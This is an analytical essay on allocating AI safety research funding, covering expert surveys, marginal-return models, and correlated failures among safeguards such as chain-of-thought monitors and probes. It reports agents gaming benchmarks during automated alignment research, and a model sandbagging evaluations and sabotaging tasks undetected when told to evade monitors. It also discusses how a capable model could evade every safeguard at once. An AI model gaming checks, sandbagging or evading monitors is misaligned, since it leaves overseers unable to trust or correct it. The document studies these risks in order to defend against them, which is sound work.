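Governments' lists tend to be less specific. One of the 15 headings in the first part of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in 2025, is "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the plan justifies this on the grounds that unpredictable AI systems are hard to use in high-stakes national security work. The heading doesn't divide resources among the three approaches, but the plan may still bring in money, since it proposes a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. In comments published by IAPS, O'Brien welcomed the item and also asked for work on neglected areas, such as interactions between AI agents. His comments match his survey, so they shouldn't count as independent support for its findings.

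A company's list of recommended research should be read differently, because the company may be describing what it wants from outsiders. Anthropic, for example, has a large interpretability team. It could leave interpretability off such a list because its own staff cover it, or include it because it wants to hire people with those skills. A foundation couldn't infer from either choice how valuable the work is.

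Some newer rankings cover other questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, far more than O'Brien and colleagues did, but asked which risks deserve priority. Someone who concludes from such a study that loss of control matters most still has to choose between interpretability, control and evaluations as ways to prevent it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) does rank areas of work, using more than 20 experts and a workshop of 14, but only within security. Other surveys could copy its practice of having experts choose the ten most important priorities and the ten most cost-effective ones separately, which lets readers see where the two lists differ.

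These sources overlap, so an allocator who treats them as independent will overestimate the agreement. The Singapore Consensus draws on the International AI Safety Report, which 29 governments back, and on other lists of research priorities. At least three of its contributors, including its lead writer Stephen Casper, are also named on the paper by Saeri and colleagues. If a topic moves from one document into the next, its second appearance adds little evidence.

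### How far to move an allocation

Lists that only name topics shouldn't change the split between approaches. They can still help an allocator find overlooked topics and see which topics governments may soon fund.

Rankings can change the split, but an allocator should first pull each score towards the average according to how noisy it is. A standard way to do this gives the survey's score a weight of

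w = s² / (s² + e²)

where e is the standard error of the score and s is how much areas truly differ from each other. The rest of the weight goes to the average of all areas. Nobody knows s, but suppose it is 0.5 points on the importance scale. The score for feature and circuit analysis then gets a weight of about 0.37, which moves its importance from 3.43 to about 3.7. Validation has a standard error of only 0.26, so its score gets a weight of about 0.78 and falls from 4.38 to about 4.3. The gap between them shrinks from roughly 0.95 to 0.6. This correction deals only with the small number of ratings, so a biased group of respondents would call for a further discount.

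A good experiment should usually count for more than a survey on the same question. O'Brien and colleagues finished collecting ratings in early March 2025, before most of the comparisons of SAEs with simpler methods and well before the J-space results. Their respondents might give higher or lower ratings now. Expert opinion deserves more weight on questions that no experiment has tested, such as whether ten years of reverse-engineering would prove useful, but experts also disagree most on these questions.

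Suppose a foundation spends $4 million a year on interpretability, with $3 million for finding features and circuits and $1 million for testing whether interpretability methods beat simpler ones. The survey, the Singapore Consensus and the experiments all support more testing, so moving $500,000 or even $1 million into testing would be reasonable. None of the rankings is strong enough to justify moving the whole $4 million to another approach or doubling the interpretability budget.

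A funder facing a large decision could get better evidence by running its own small survey. It might ask 20 people from different parts of the field to divide a hypothetical $10 million among six approaches, state which one they work on, and give their reasons. Everyone would be comparing the same options, and the funder could check how the average allocations change when it leaves out each person's allocation to their own approach.

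## Working out where the next dollar or researcher does most good

A funder considering an approach needs to know its marginal return, the extra benefit from the next dollar or researcher, rather than the average benefit so far. An approach that has achieved a lot can still be a poor choice for the next grant if other funders have already paid for its best projects.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

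Funders often break a marginal return into three factors:

- Importance is the good that would come from solving some fraction of a problem.
- Tractability is the fraction of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar would increase those resources.

When we multiply them, the middle terms cancel:

(good / fraction solved) × (fraction solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / dollar) = good / dollar

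Neglectedness can then be measured by the percentage that new money adds to a field's funding. An extra $1 million adds 5% to a field with $20 million and less than 2% to a field with $60 million. But the smaller field may be small because nobody has a good idea for it, in which case its tractability is close to zero and the extra money would do little good there.

O'Brien and colleagues defined tractability differently in their 2025 survey, by asking what an extra $10 million over two years would achieve. That sum would double the budget of an area with $5 million a year but increase a $50 million annual budget by only a tenth. Respondents who thought about this already allowed for neglectedness in their ratings, so a funder who multiplies the survey's scores by neglectedness may count it twice.

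The three factors lead to a rule for dividing money. Suppose the next dollar does more good in oversight than in interpretability. Moving a dollar from interpretability to oversight then raises the total benefit. As more money moves, oversight researchers use up their best projects and the marginal return there falls. Interpretability loses its weakest projects first, so its marginal return rises. The total stops growing when the two returns are equal. In symbols, if spending s₁ and s₂ on two approaches produces V₁(s₁) and V₂(s₂), and s₁ + s₂ is fixed, the best split satisfies

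V₁′(s₁) = V₂′(s₂)

A single funder can only add their own money to what others spend, so each dollar should go to whichever approach has the highest marginal return at that point. Some approaches may get nothing from that funder.

### An invented example

Suppose the value of an approach is a·ln(s), where s is everyone's total spending on it in millions of dollars and a is a constant. Each doubling of spending then adds the same value, whether from $10 million to $20 million or from $100 million to $200 million. The marginal return is a/s, where a combines importance and tractability, and 1/s is neglectedness.

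Suppose a research area that has received s million dollars has produced a ln(s) units of value, where a reflects how productive the area is. If interpretability has a = 3 and s = 60, and oversight has a = 2 and s = 20, then interpretability has produced about twice as much value in total (12.3 units against 6.0). But the next dollar would do more good in oversight, because the marginal return is a/s, which is 0.10 units per million dollars for oversight and 0.05 for interpretability.

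A funder with $20 million should put all of it into oversight. That raises oversight's spending to $40 million and lowers its marginal return to 2/40 = 0.05, the same as interpretability's. The field then has $60 million in interpretability and $40 million in oversight, which is the best split of $100 million under these assumptions, even though this funder gave nothing to interpretability.

A funder could easily get this wrong by copying the ideal split for the whole field. If they correctly believe that 60% of the field's money should go to interpretability, they might give it 60% of their own, or $12 million. Their grants would then add 1.22 units of value instead of 1.39, a loss of 12%. An even split would lose only 8%, and giving everything to interpretability would lose 38%. In this example, a funder who gets the direction right doesn't lose much by getting the amount somewhat wrong.

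### How easily the answer changes

A funder can estimate s from published budgets and staff counts, though the interpretability counts given earlier vary by a factor of two or more depending on the definition. The constant a comes from judgement, because nobody has measured how much risk doubling interpretability spending would remove, and ratings on a 1-to-5 agreement scale can't be converted into units of risk.

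The table below keeps oversight at a = 2 and changes only the value for interpretability.

| a for interpretability | Its marginal return before the grant | Grant to interpretability | Grant to oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.033 | $0 | $20 million |
| 3 | 0.050 | $0 | $20 million |
| 4 | 0.067 | $6.7 million | $13.3 million |
| 6 | 0.100 | $15 million | $5 million |
| 8 | 0.133 | $20 million | $0 |

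Doubling a from 3 to 6 moves three-quarters of the money. Two well-informed people could easily disagree by that much, since the seven experts who rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis in 2025 gave ratings ranging from 1 to 5. If the funder assumes a = 3 when the true value is 6, the grants achieve about 22% less than they could have.

A funder who is unsure about a can use its average, because value in this formula is proportional to a. Someone who thinks 2 and 6 are equally likely should give the same grants as someone who is certain that a is 4. Uncertainty alone is no reason to split the money evenly, though it can be a reason to pay for information before deciding.

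The value of a and the spending figure also have to cover the same work. Suppose the $60 million covers all work on model internals, and $24 million of it pays for reverse-engineering. Dividing the whole group's a of 3 by 24 gives 0.125, which makes reverse-engineering look better than oversight. But this is a mistake, because it includes the benefits of probes and steering and leaves out their cost. Reverse-engineering needs its own value of a, which its critics would set much lower.

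Other funders' plans also matter. Suppose two funders have $20 million each, and both see that oversight has twice the marginal return. If they don't talk to each other, both put everything into oversight. Spending on oversight then rises to $60 million, and its marginal return falls to 0.033, below interpretability's. Together they should have given $28 million to oversight and $12 million to interpretability. So s should be the total that all funders will have spent by the time the grant takes effect. Last year's spending can be a poor guide to that total, since Coefficient's commitments to AI safety roughly tripled within a year.

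Advice about careers and grants goes out of date for the same reason. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team argues that, "on the margin", more researchers who share the team's goals should take a pragmatic approach. That could be true today and false after enough people have followed the advice.

### When returns increase

The first dollars in an empty field may achieve very little, because the first researchers have no tools, no colleagues to check their work and no students to continue it. The formula a·ln(s) nevertheless assigns those dollars an almost infinite value.

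Suppose two programmes each need $60 million to deliver anything, and $80 million is available. An even split gives each $40 million and produces nothing. Giving $60 million to one programme produces a result and leaves $20 million, which can fund work that needs less money to produce results or be kept in reserve in case the programme costs more than expected.

The marginal-return rule fails here. With $40 million in each programme, one more dollar would achieve nothing in either, so the marginal returns are equal, at zero, and the worst split satisfies the rule for the best one. When there are thresholds, a funder has to compare the total results of different plans. Funders should avoid concentrating on the same approach when returns diminish, but with a threshold, two funders with $40 million each need to choose the same programme.

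Some safety researchers argue that the field should support a broad portfolio of approaches. They compare the field to an investor, who can lose everything by putting all their money into the option that looks best. They add that the factors behind safety multiply together, so neglecting one can cancel progress on the others. In their view, individual researchers can still specialise, as long as they don't all specialise in the same thing.

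Investors diversify to reduce variance and accept a lower average return in exchange, but lower variance as such is no use to somebody who wants to make a catastrophe less likely. They should instead ask what each person does best and whether each approach has increasing or diminishing returns. Returns probably increase at first, because research is very hard to do alone, and diminish later. But safety research is so small compared with machine learning as a whole that nobody knows when returns start to diminish. If alignment work reduces risk only once it is fully mature, returns might keep increasing for a long time, and the field should concentrate on the kind of AI system most likely to become dangerous.

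The reply is right about variance, and the point about multiplication is also weaker than it looks. Maximising 3·ln(x) + 2·ln(y) is the same as maximising x³y², so the earlier example already covers two approaches whose benefits multiply, and its best split is still 60 to 40. Multiplication is a good reason not to leave an essential approach with nothing, but it doesn't show that the approaches should get similar amounts.

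Whether funding thresholds matter depends on the approach. O'Brien and colleagues found eight areas that experts rated as highly important but thought $10 million over two years would do little to advance. Some involved understanding models deeply, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't state. The others were in security engineering, such as protecting the keys to model weights and the supply chain for hardware and software. These areas may need more than $10 million to make progress, or they may be hard at any budget. Spending $100 million would help in the first case but waste more money in the second.

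Partial success at ambitious interpretability can't guarantee that a model is safe, since a list of 90% of its features can't rule out a dangerous one in the remaining 10%. But each explained circuit could help people debug models. A funder who wants a guarantee should therefore fund a programme only if it is large enough to have a real chance of providing one. Small grants towards a guarantee would need another justification, such as training researchers.

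Interpretability has a couple of hundred people and free tutorials, so the field as a whole has probably passed the stage where researchers lack colleagues and tools. That is some evidence that returns have begun to diminish, though they could diminish slowly. In the 2025 survey, 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability. Therefore, few of them thought that technical safety research lacked good uses for another $10 million.

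### Shortages that money can't quickly fix

The examples so far treat money as the only scarce resource. Suppose a subfield has five experienced supervisors with time for four new researchers each, and a researcher costs $200,000 a year. The first $4 million pays for 20 supervised researchers. The next $1 million pays for five more with nobody to supervise them, so its marginal return may be close to zero even if the subfield's budget makes it look neglected.

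The funder might do better to spend that $1 million on freeing up supervisors, for instance by hiring engineers or managers to take over some of their work. Training new supervisors would take longer. MATS ranked a smaller share of its interpretability applicants than of its control and oversight applicants. If both groups of applicants were equally strong, another supervisor would have been somewhat more valuable in interpretability, even if another dollar would not have been.

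Lack of access to closed models can be an even harder limit. O'Brien and colleagues recommend targeted talent programmes and subsidised access to frontier models alongside research funding. A grant for research that relies on model internals may need to come with an access agreement. Otherwise, it will pay for work on open models, and the results might not carry over to closed ones.

Computing power can also run short. A company's staff may have to wait for chips that it could otherwise use to train its next product, so the rule applies to chip-hours as much as to dollars. If interpretability gets more from the next researcher and control gets more from the next thousand chip-hours, the company should give the researcher to interpretability and the chip-hours to control, instead of moving a single "safety budget" between them.

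The marginal return on a researcher also depends on their strengths. Suppose an average researcher does twice as much good in control as in interpretability. Someone three times as productive in interpretability as in control would do more good by staying in interpretability, while someone one and a half times as productive there would do more good by moving. The gap in productivity may be smaller than researchers fear. Nanda's team reports that the skills, tools and tastes of interpretability researchers transfer well to important and neglected problems outside the classic field.

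### What automated research makes cheap

AI systems can now do some safety research themselves, which changes what human researchers should spend their time on. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks.

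For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, chose a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A separate monitor checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single high-end chip, received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. The agents never saw the test examples, and the researchers hid one further benchmark from them.

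The best methods improved all ten behaviours, and the gains carried over to the hidden benchmarks and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that these methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers who had each published on at least one of the behaviours got up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents running for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's full eight hours. The $960 excludes the chips used for training, the monitor and all the human work of building the experiment.

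The comparison also favors the agents in other ways. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the average human proposal, but Anthropic says their best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

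They also started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups performed similarly. This suggests experienced researchers add little by choosing a starting point for this kind of search. But all the agents read the published literature, so human ideas may still be necessary. When the researchers removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they tried this only once.

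Some of that literature was interpretability research. On jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with edits to the refusal direction that Arditi, Nanda and colleagues had found. On sycophancy, they used steering to produce cleaner training examples. A discovery about model internals may therefore become more valuable when agents can try it in many combinations at little expense.

Other studies had already found that agents could do parts of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with minimal human intervention. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, in a scalable oversight experiment, agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. All three projects come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme,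 so independent replications would be valuable.

It is tempting to conclude that funders should move their money to whatever agents do cheaply, or away from it. In the formula used earlier, neither follows. If agents make every dollar in a field buy ten times as much research, the field's value becomes

a·ln(10s) = a·ln(10) + a·ln(s)

and the marginal return is still a/s. The next dollar buys ten times as much, but the field also has ten times as much already. The case for moving money comes from the steps that stay expensive.

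Suppose it takes $300,000 of human work to discover a failure and build a good test for it, and another $300,000 to fix it. A budget of $6 million then covers ten failures. If agents reduce the cost of a fix to $10,000, the same budget covers 19. Halving the cost of a fix to $5,000 would leave that number at 19, but halving the cost of discovery and testing would raise it to 37. Almost all the value of further savings is therefore in discovery and testing.

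Chen and colleagues describe the limit in similar terms. Agents need a benchmark to improve against, and nobody has built one for some failures because they are new, rare or too mild in today's models. The benchmarks they used also took human effort, since the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses themselves before accepting each one. They found that training against a single benchmark didn't produce improvements that generalised.

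Anthropic's assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models describes a failure that nobody had a test for. The company writes that its audits before release did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Agents could now try to train the behaviour away, but only because the incidents revealed it.

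This favours interpretability and new evaluations that help people discover failures. If agents do most of the training, they will make models look good on whatever tests they receive, so internal measurements that nobody trains against become more useful.

Agents may also lower the cost of interpretability work that already has a clear score. They could probably tune probes on labelled data or search for SAE designs that reconstruct activations more accurately, although none of these three projects gave them such a task. People would still have to choose the score. SAEs can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the true features, so agents that pursued reconstruction would quickly improve at it without necessarily finding more of those features. Funding a better measure of understanding could redirect all of that automated work.

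Checking the agents also takes effort. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. The agents mostly retrained the same method, hoping for a lucky score, but some copied a benchmark's format in their training data and tried to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate may not hold for future agents.

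The test for side effects had a subtler problem. All ten of the best methods made the models worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the behaviours, but they passed because the test was too small to reject a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Someone has to notice such weaknesses before a company relies on the results, and in this study human researchers did.

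The timing of a grant matters too. If agents will soon do a kind of work for $4 an hour, a funder has little reason to pay people $150 an hour for it now, unless the result is urgent. Work with a long lead time, such as training supervisors or negotiating access to models, is a better use of money now. Some automated work may stay slow. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when a model works on a task for days, and then each attempt at a fix would need many long runs. Computing power would then limit the research more than ideas or staff would, and a funder might achieve more by buying chips than by paying another salary.

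## Choosing approaches that do not all fail together

A funder can estimate every marginal return correctly, choose the best grants and still end up with a poor portfolio. Suppose the five best grants all fund better ways to read a model's written reasoning. If the next generation of models stops reasoning in readable text, all five lose most of their value at once.

### Two reasons to diversify

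People who recommend a diverse set of approaches may want the field to pursue several research programmes, because nobody knows which will succeed. Or they may want companies to layer their safeguards, because every safeguard has gaps that another may cover.

A set of grants can include many bets but few layers of defense, or the reverse. Three teams working on rival SAE designs are three bets, but a company would probably use only the best design, so they would add at most one layer. A probe, a block on internet access and human review of suspicious actions are three layers, but none is much of a bet because each already works to some degree.

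### Where the comparison with investing breaks down

A funder who cares only about expected benefit has no use for lower variance, but may still support several approaches because each has diminishing returns and small grants offer a chance to learn.

Even a funder who doesn't care about variance should care whether research programmes fail together, because successes in safety research don't add up the way investment returns do. The expected return on two shares is the same whether or not they rise and fall together. But suppose two research programmes each have a 30% chance of producing a reliable test for deception, and the field needs only one such test. If the programmes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. If both rest on the same assumption and always succeed or fail together, the chance is only 30%, even though each programme is as promising as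 before.

This applies less to research whose benefits add up. If two debugging tools prevent different accidents, the success of one doesn't reduce the value of the other.

Investors can also use years of prices to estimate how shares move together. Nobody has a comparable record of AI safeguards failing against a dangerous system, so a safety funder has to estimate how likely methods are to fail together mostly by examining the assumptions behind each one.

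### Spreading research across assumptions

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, made an early case for this kind of diversification in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017). She argued that research teams should start from different assumptions, so that at least some of those assumptions would turn out to be right.

She first discussed assumptions about how closely future AI will resemble today's. Researchers who expect a close resemblance should run experiments on current systems, since their problems will probably carry over and become more severe, while those who don't should work from first principles or look for other designs. She also asked whether people should define a concept such as "low impact" directly or have a system learn it from human feedback, and whether future AI will be one unified agent or many separately trained parts. She wanted more researchers to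 work on the many-part case because few were doing so.

By this standard, a research programme can be valuable because its assumptions are unusual. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for mathematical work on idealised agents. Its research was controversial but rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

Most interpretability research depends on future models closely resembling current ones, because a circuit found in one of today's models is useful later only if later models compute in similar ways. Probes, jailbreak defences and chain-of-thought monitoring depend on much the same assumption. A funder who moves money from sparse autoencoders to chain-of-thought monitoring therefore changes the method but still relies on future systems resembling current ones.

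Krakovna's argument doesn't determine how much an unlikely assumption deserves. Suppose there is a 90% chance that future systems resemble today's and a 10% chance that they don't, and that work on each case is useless in the other. If every doubling of spending adds the same value in the case it is for, the field should maximise

0.9·ln(x) + 0.1·ln(y)

where x and y are the amounts spent on the two cases. The best split is 90 to 10, the same as the probabilities. The unlikely case gets some money, but far less than half.

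### Which techniques share failure conditions

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies reasoning similar to Krakovna's to layers of safeguards rather than bets. It starts from the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures always coincide, the failure rate stays at 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

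To find out which case is closer to the truth, they took seven alignment techniques and asked whether each could fail under seven conditions. These were:

- companies being unwilling to pay the technique's cost in money or performance
- very high or suddenly rising AI capabilities
- models becoming deceptive early in training
- AI systems colluding with each other
- narrow training on something bad, such as insecure code, making a model misbehave broadly
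- judging an answer being no easier than producing it
- models generalising from their safety training in dangerous ways

Training on human ratings was vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Training on ratings from another AI was vulnerable to six, and so was weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one. All three techniques were vulnerable to the same five conditions, so using them together adds much less protection than using three techniques that fail under different conditions.

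Representation engineering, the method that Hendrycks and Hiscott favour, was vulnerable to only two conditions, early deception and dangerous generalisation. Debate between AI systems resisted early deception but was vulnerable to five other conditions. Dangerous generalisation was the only condition that clearly affected both methods, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. They also conclude that research should often favour a technique that fails for different reasons from the others over a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

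This supports funding work on model internals, but Dung and Mai rate representation engineering generously. They think it will probably work on arbitrarily capable systems because it finds the circuits that drive a behaviour, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott value it partly because it doesn't require finding those circuits. Dung and Mai also mention that it could fail if dangerous behaviour has no stable internal representation. This isn't one of their seven conditions because they counted only those that might affect many techniques, so a technique with its own weaknesses looks safer than it is.

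The analysis is presented as exploratory, and it rests more on argument than on measurement. It also leaves out monitoring, evaluations and AI control, interpretability's main rivals for funding. The table below compares a wider set of approaches by what each needs to work. The entries are rough judgements about typical projects.

| Approach | Access to internals | Honest written reasoning | A model that is not deceptive | Today's architectures | Years of further research |
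|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious interpretability | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Probes and steering | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Black-box evaluations | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Training on human or AI ratings | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Debate between AI systems | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| AI control | No | No | No | No | Partly |
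| Theoretical work | No | No | No | No | Yes |

"Access to internals" means being able to read a model's activations. Training changes a model's parameters but doesn't require anyone to read its activations, so it gets a "no".

Approaches with a "yes" in the same column can fail together. Black-box evaluations and training on ratings are the clearest example, because a model that behaves well only to satisfy its raters will probably satisfy its testers too. Ambitious interpretability and theoretical work use very different methods, but neither will be ready if dangerous systems arrive in two years, so funding both does not hedge against short timelines.

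AI control has no "yes" in the table because its designers planned for most of these assumptions to fail. In a comment on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one control researcher wrote that all of their group's research so far had basically assumed that chain-of-thought monitoring would be unavailable. A control scheme whose monitor relies on written reasoning would need a "yes" in the written-reasoning column. Control also makes assumptions that aren't in the table, such as that people or trusted models can recognise a harmful action.

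### What correlation costs

If two safeguards fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, the chance that both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a company monitors its model's written reasoning and misses 20% of harmful actions. It adds a second monitor of the same kind, which also misses 20%. If their misses were independent, both monitors would miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of harmful actions. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, both would miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times as many.

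The company could instead add a probe that misses 40% of harmful actions but fails independently of the first monitor. Together, the two would miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of harmful actions. The probe alone misses twice as many as the extra monitor, but it is the better addition. A second check helps only with the actions that the first monitor misses, and the probe misses 40% of those while the extra monitor misses 60%.

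The probe doesn't have to be perfectly independent of the first monitor to be the better addition. If their correlation were 0.2, they would together miss just under 12%, still slightly better than with the extra monitor. Above about 0.2, the extra monitor is better. It would also be better if the probe were independent but the two monitors' correlation were below 0.25.

Extra layers also create more review work, which these figures don't include. Suppose the monitor and the probe each raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless actions, and the company reviews everything that either one flags. If the false alarms are independent, reviewers have to look at almost 10% of harmless actions. With two monitors that always made the same mistakes, they would have to look at only 5%.

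### Why written reasoning may not stay readable

Monitoring written reasoning is one of the main safeguards that AI companies now rely on. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why it works. First, models tend to write out their reasoning even when the task doesn't require it. Second, hard tasks do require it because of how the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, is built. A transformer passes each word through a fixed stack of layers, and the result of a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it back. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text at some point.

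The text could still leave out the incriminating part, and several changes could make it less informative:

- Training that rewards only correct final answers may let the reasoning drift away from ordinary language.
- If developers train the reasoning itself to look acceptable, it may stop reflecting how the model decides.
- New architectures might let a model do long chains of reasoning without writing anything.

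Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend the method only alongside other safeguards, and ask developers to track whether it still works. This agreement was unusually broad, because Korbak's group included people from most of the leading AI companies and from groups that criticise those companies.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote while reasoning. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, controlled its reasoning better than the previous one and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected.

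Those tests show what the model can do when someone asks it to hide, not what it tends to do. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor and saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. The company still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI has also changed its models' architecture to let them think for longer before producing each piece of written reasoning, which may leave less of the thinking in the text. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

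OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the problem will grow. The researchers measured how well models can reason without writing anything and control what they write. Better basic language ability and some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over writing. Both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for how easily people can monitor a model, but the results led the researchers to expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

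Monitoring a model's written reasoning may be unreliable even on hard tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that a model can need written reasoning to do a task and still leave out something that influenced its answer. The experiments covered only harmless behaviour in models with at most 31 billion parameters, so they don't show how often a monitor would miss a dangerous plan.

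This makes variety among safeguards more valuable. Suppose the models in the earlier example become harder to monitor, so that every chain-of-thought monitor misses 40% of harmful actions. Two such monitors with a correlation of 0.5 would together miss 28%, up from 12%. One monitor and the independent probe would together miss 16%, up from 8%. The increase is twice as large, in percentage points, for the company that relied entirely on written reasoning.

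### Whether interpretability fails independently

Interpretability seems a natural addition to behavioural tests and chain-of-thought monitoring because it uses a different source of evidence. It has sometimes found things that both of the others missed. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, Anthropic's tools detected that the model believed it was being tested when it hadn't said so. A few such cases show that the correlation is below 1, but the argument for the 40% probe holds only if it is below about 0.2.

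There is good reason to expect some correlation between failures in monitoring a model's written reasoning and failures in monitoring its activations. Korbak and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning directly rewards neither, so both can contain an intention that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. But training on the answers can indirectly change the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. It could change the activations in the same way, and then the reasoning and activations would become less informative at the same time.

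Researchers can also accidentally correlate the failures of different approaches. To train a probe for deception, they need examples, which they may collect from transcripts where a model's behaviour or reasoning revealed the deception. The probe then learns to recognise deception that shows in transcripts and may miss the kind that doesn't, which is the kind the company wanted it to catch. Researchers can avoid this problem by using examples from a model they have instructed to lie, though its internal activity may be different when it lies on its own initiative.

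A model used to read the evidence can also introduce shared mistakes. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a warning from the UK AI Security Institute that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. In one of its simulations, a monitor from the same family as the model it was watching missed more violations when it received the full written reasoning as well as the record of actions. OpenAI did not explain why. Tools that describe activations in words also rely on language models, so a company that uses one model family for everything may have fewer independent checks than it thinks.

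New architectures could make interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring either more or less likely to fail together. If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, its text becomes less informative, but its activations contain more of the reasoning. Interpretability would then be most useful when chain-of-thought monitoring fails. Some commenters on Nanda's post expected people to be able to read this hidden reasoning at least partly, and suggested using interpretability to check whether a written explanation is faithful. But researchers developed current interpretability tools on ordinary transformers and might have to rebuild them, leaving a period when neither method works well.

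Accidental failures may be independent, but a capable model that tries to evade its overseers can look for a plan that gets past every safeguard at once. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) accepts that a powerful enough misaligned system could push the correlation between failures to 1, but argues that the system wouldn't know exactly which defences were in place. This is a reason to keep some details of monitoring secret, though secrecy offers less protection against a model that has read the published research on probes, and none against one that gains access to the company's code.

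To measure the correlation, researchers would have to run several tools on the same flawed models and publish which flaws each tool missed, not just each tool's success rate. Suppose a chain-of-thought monitor misses 20 of 100 planted flaws and a probe misses 40. If the probe misses 8 of the monitor's 20, the two tools' failures look independent, whereas 12 would suggest a correlation of about 0.2. With 20 cases, the standard error of the probe's miss rate on those flaws is about 11 percentage points, so 8 and 12 are hard to tell apart. AuditBench's 56 models share only 14 hidden behaviours, so a reliable estimate would need a much larger collection. Even then, the estimate would apply only to flaws that models don't actively conceal from both tools.

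Until someone makes such measurements, the argument that interpretability would fail independently of other approaches is plausible but weak. It is stronger for a probe than for interpretability as a whole if researchers trained the probe without using written reasoning and the company never trains its model against the probe.

### Paying to find out

Uncertainty about which approach will work may justify a small experiment before a large commitment. Suppose a funder can spend the whole budget on option A, which yields 10 units of benefit, or on option B, which yields 30 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. B yields 7.5 on average, so a funder who has to choose now should choose A. Splitting the budget evenly would yield 8.75 on average, which is also less than A yields.

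Now suppose a pilot study costs a tenth of the budget and settles whether B works. With probability 0.25 it does, and the funder puts the remaining nine-tenths into B for a yield of 27. Otherwise the money goes to A and yields 9. The expected value is

0.25 × 27 + 0.75 × 9 = 13.5

This is 3.5 more than the funder could get without the pilot. A pilot is valuable only if its result could change the funder's decision, so a funder who would choose A whatever the pilot found should not pay for it. In this example, a perfect pilot is worth buying if it costs less than a third of the budget.

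A real pilot's results can be wrong. If this pilot's result were correct 80% of the time, both when B works and when it doesn't, the expected value would fall to 11.25. At 70% it would be about 10.1, barely better than choosing A immediately. The calculations also assume that returns are proportional to spending and that nothing is lost by waiting. The second assumption matters if the pilot takes two of the five years that remain.

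A can reasonably stand for extending monitoring methods that already work, and B for an ambitious interpretability programme. Gao's team could run a pilot for B by scoring its explanations on randomly chosen parts of a model. A poor result after a year wouldn't prove that a ten-year programme would fail, so the pilot's accuracy might be closer to 70% than to 100%. Testing whether probes catch what chain-of-thought monitors miss would probably give a more reliable answer about A, because the methods already exist.

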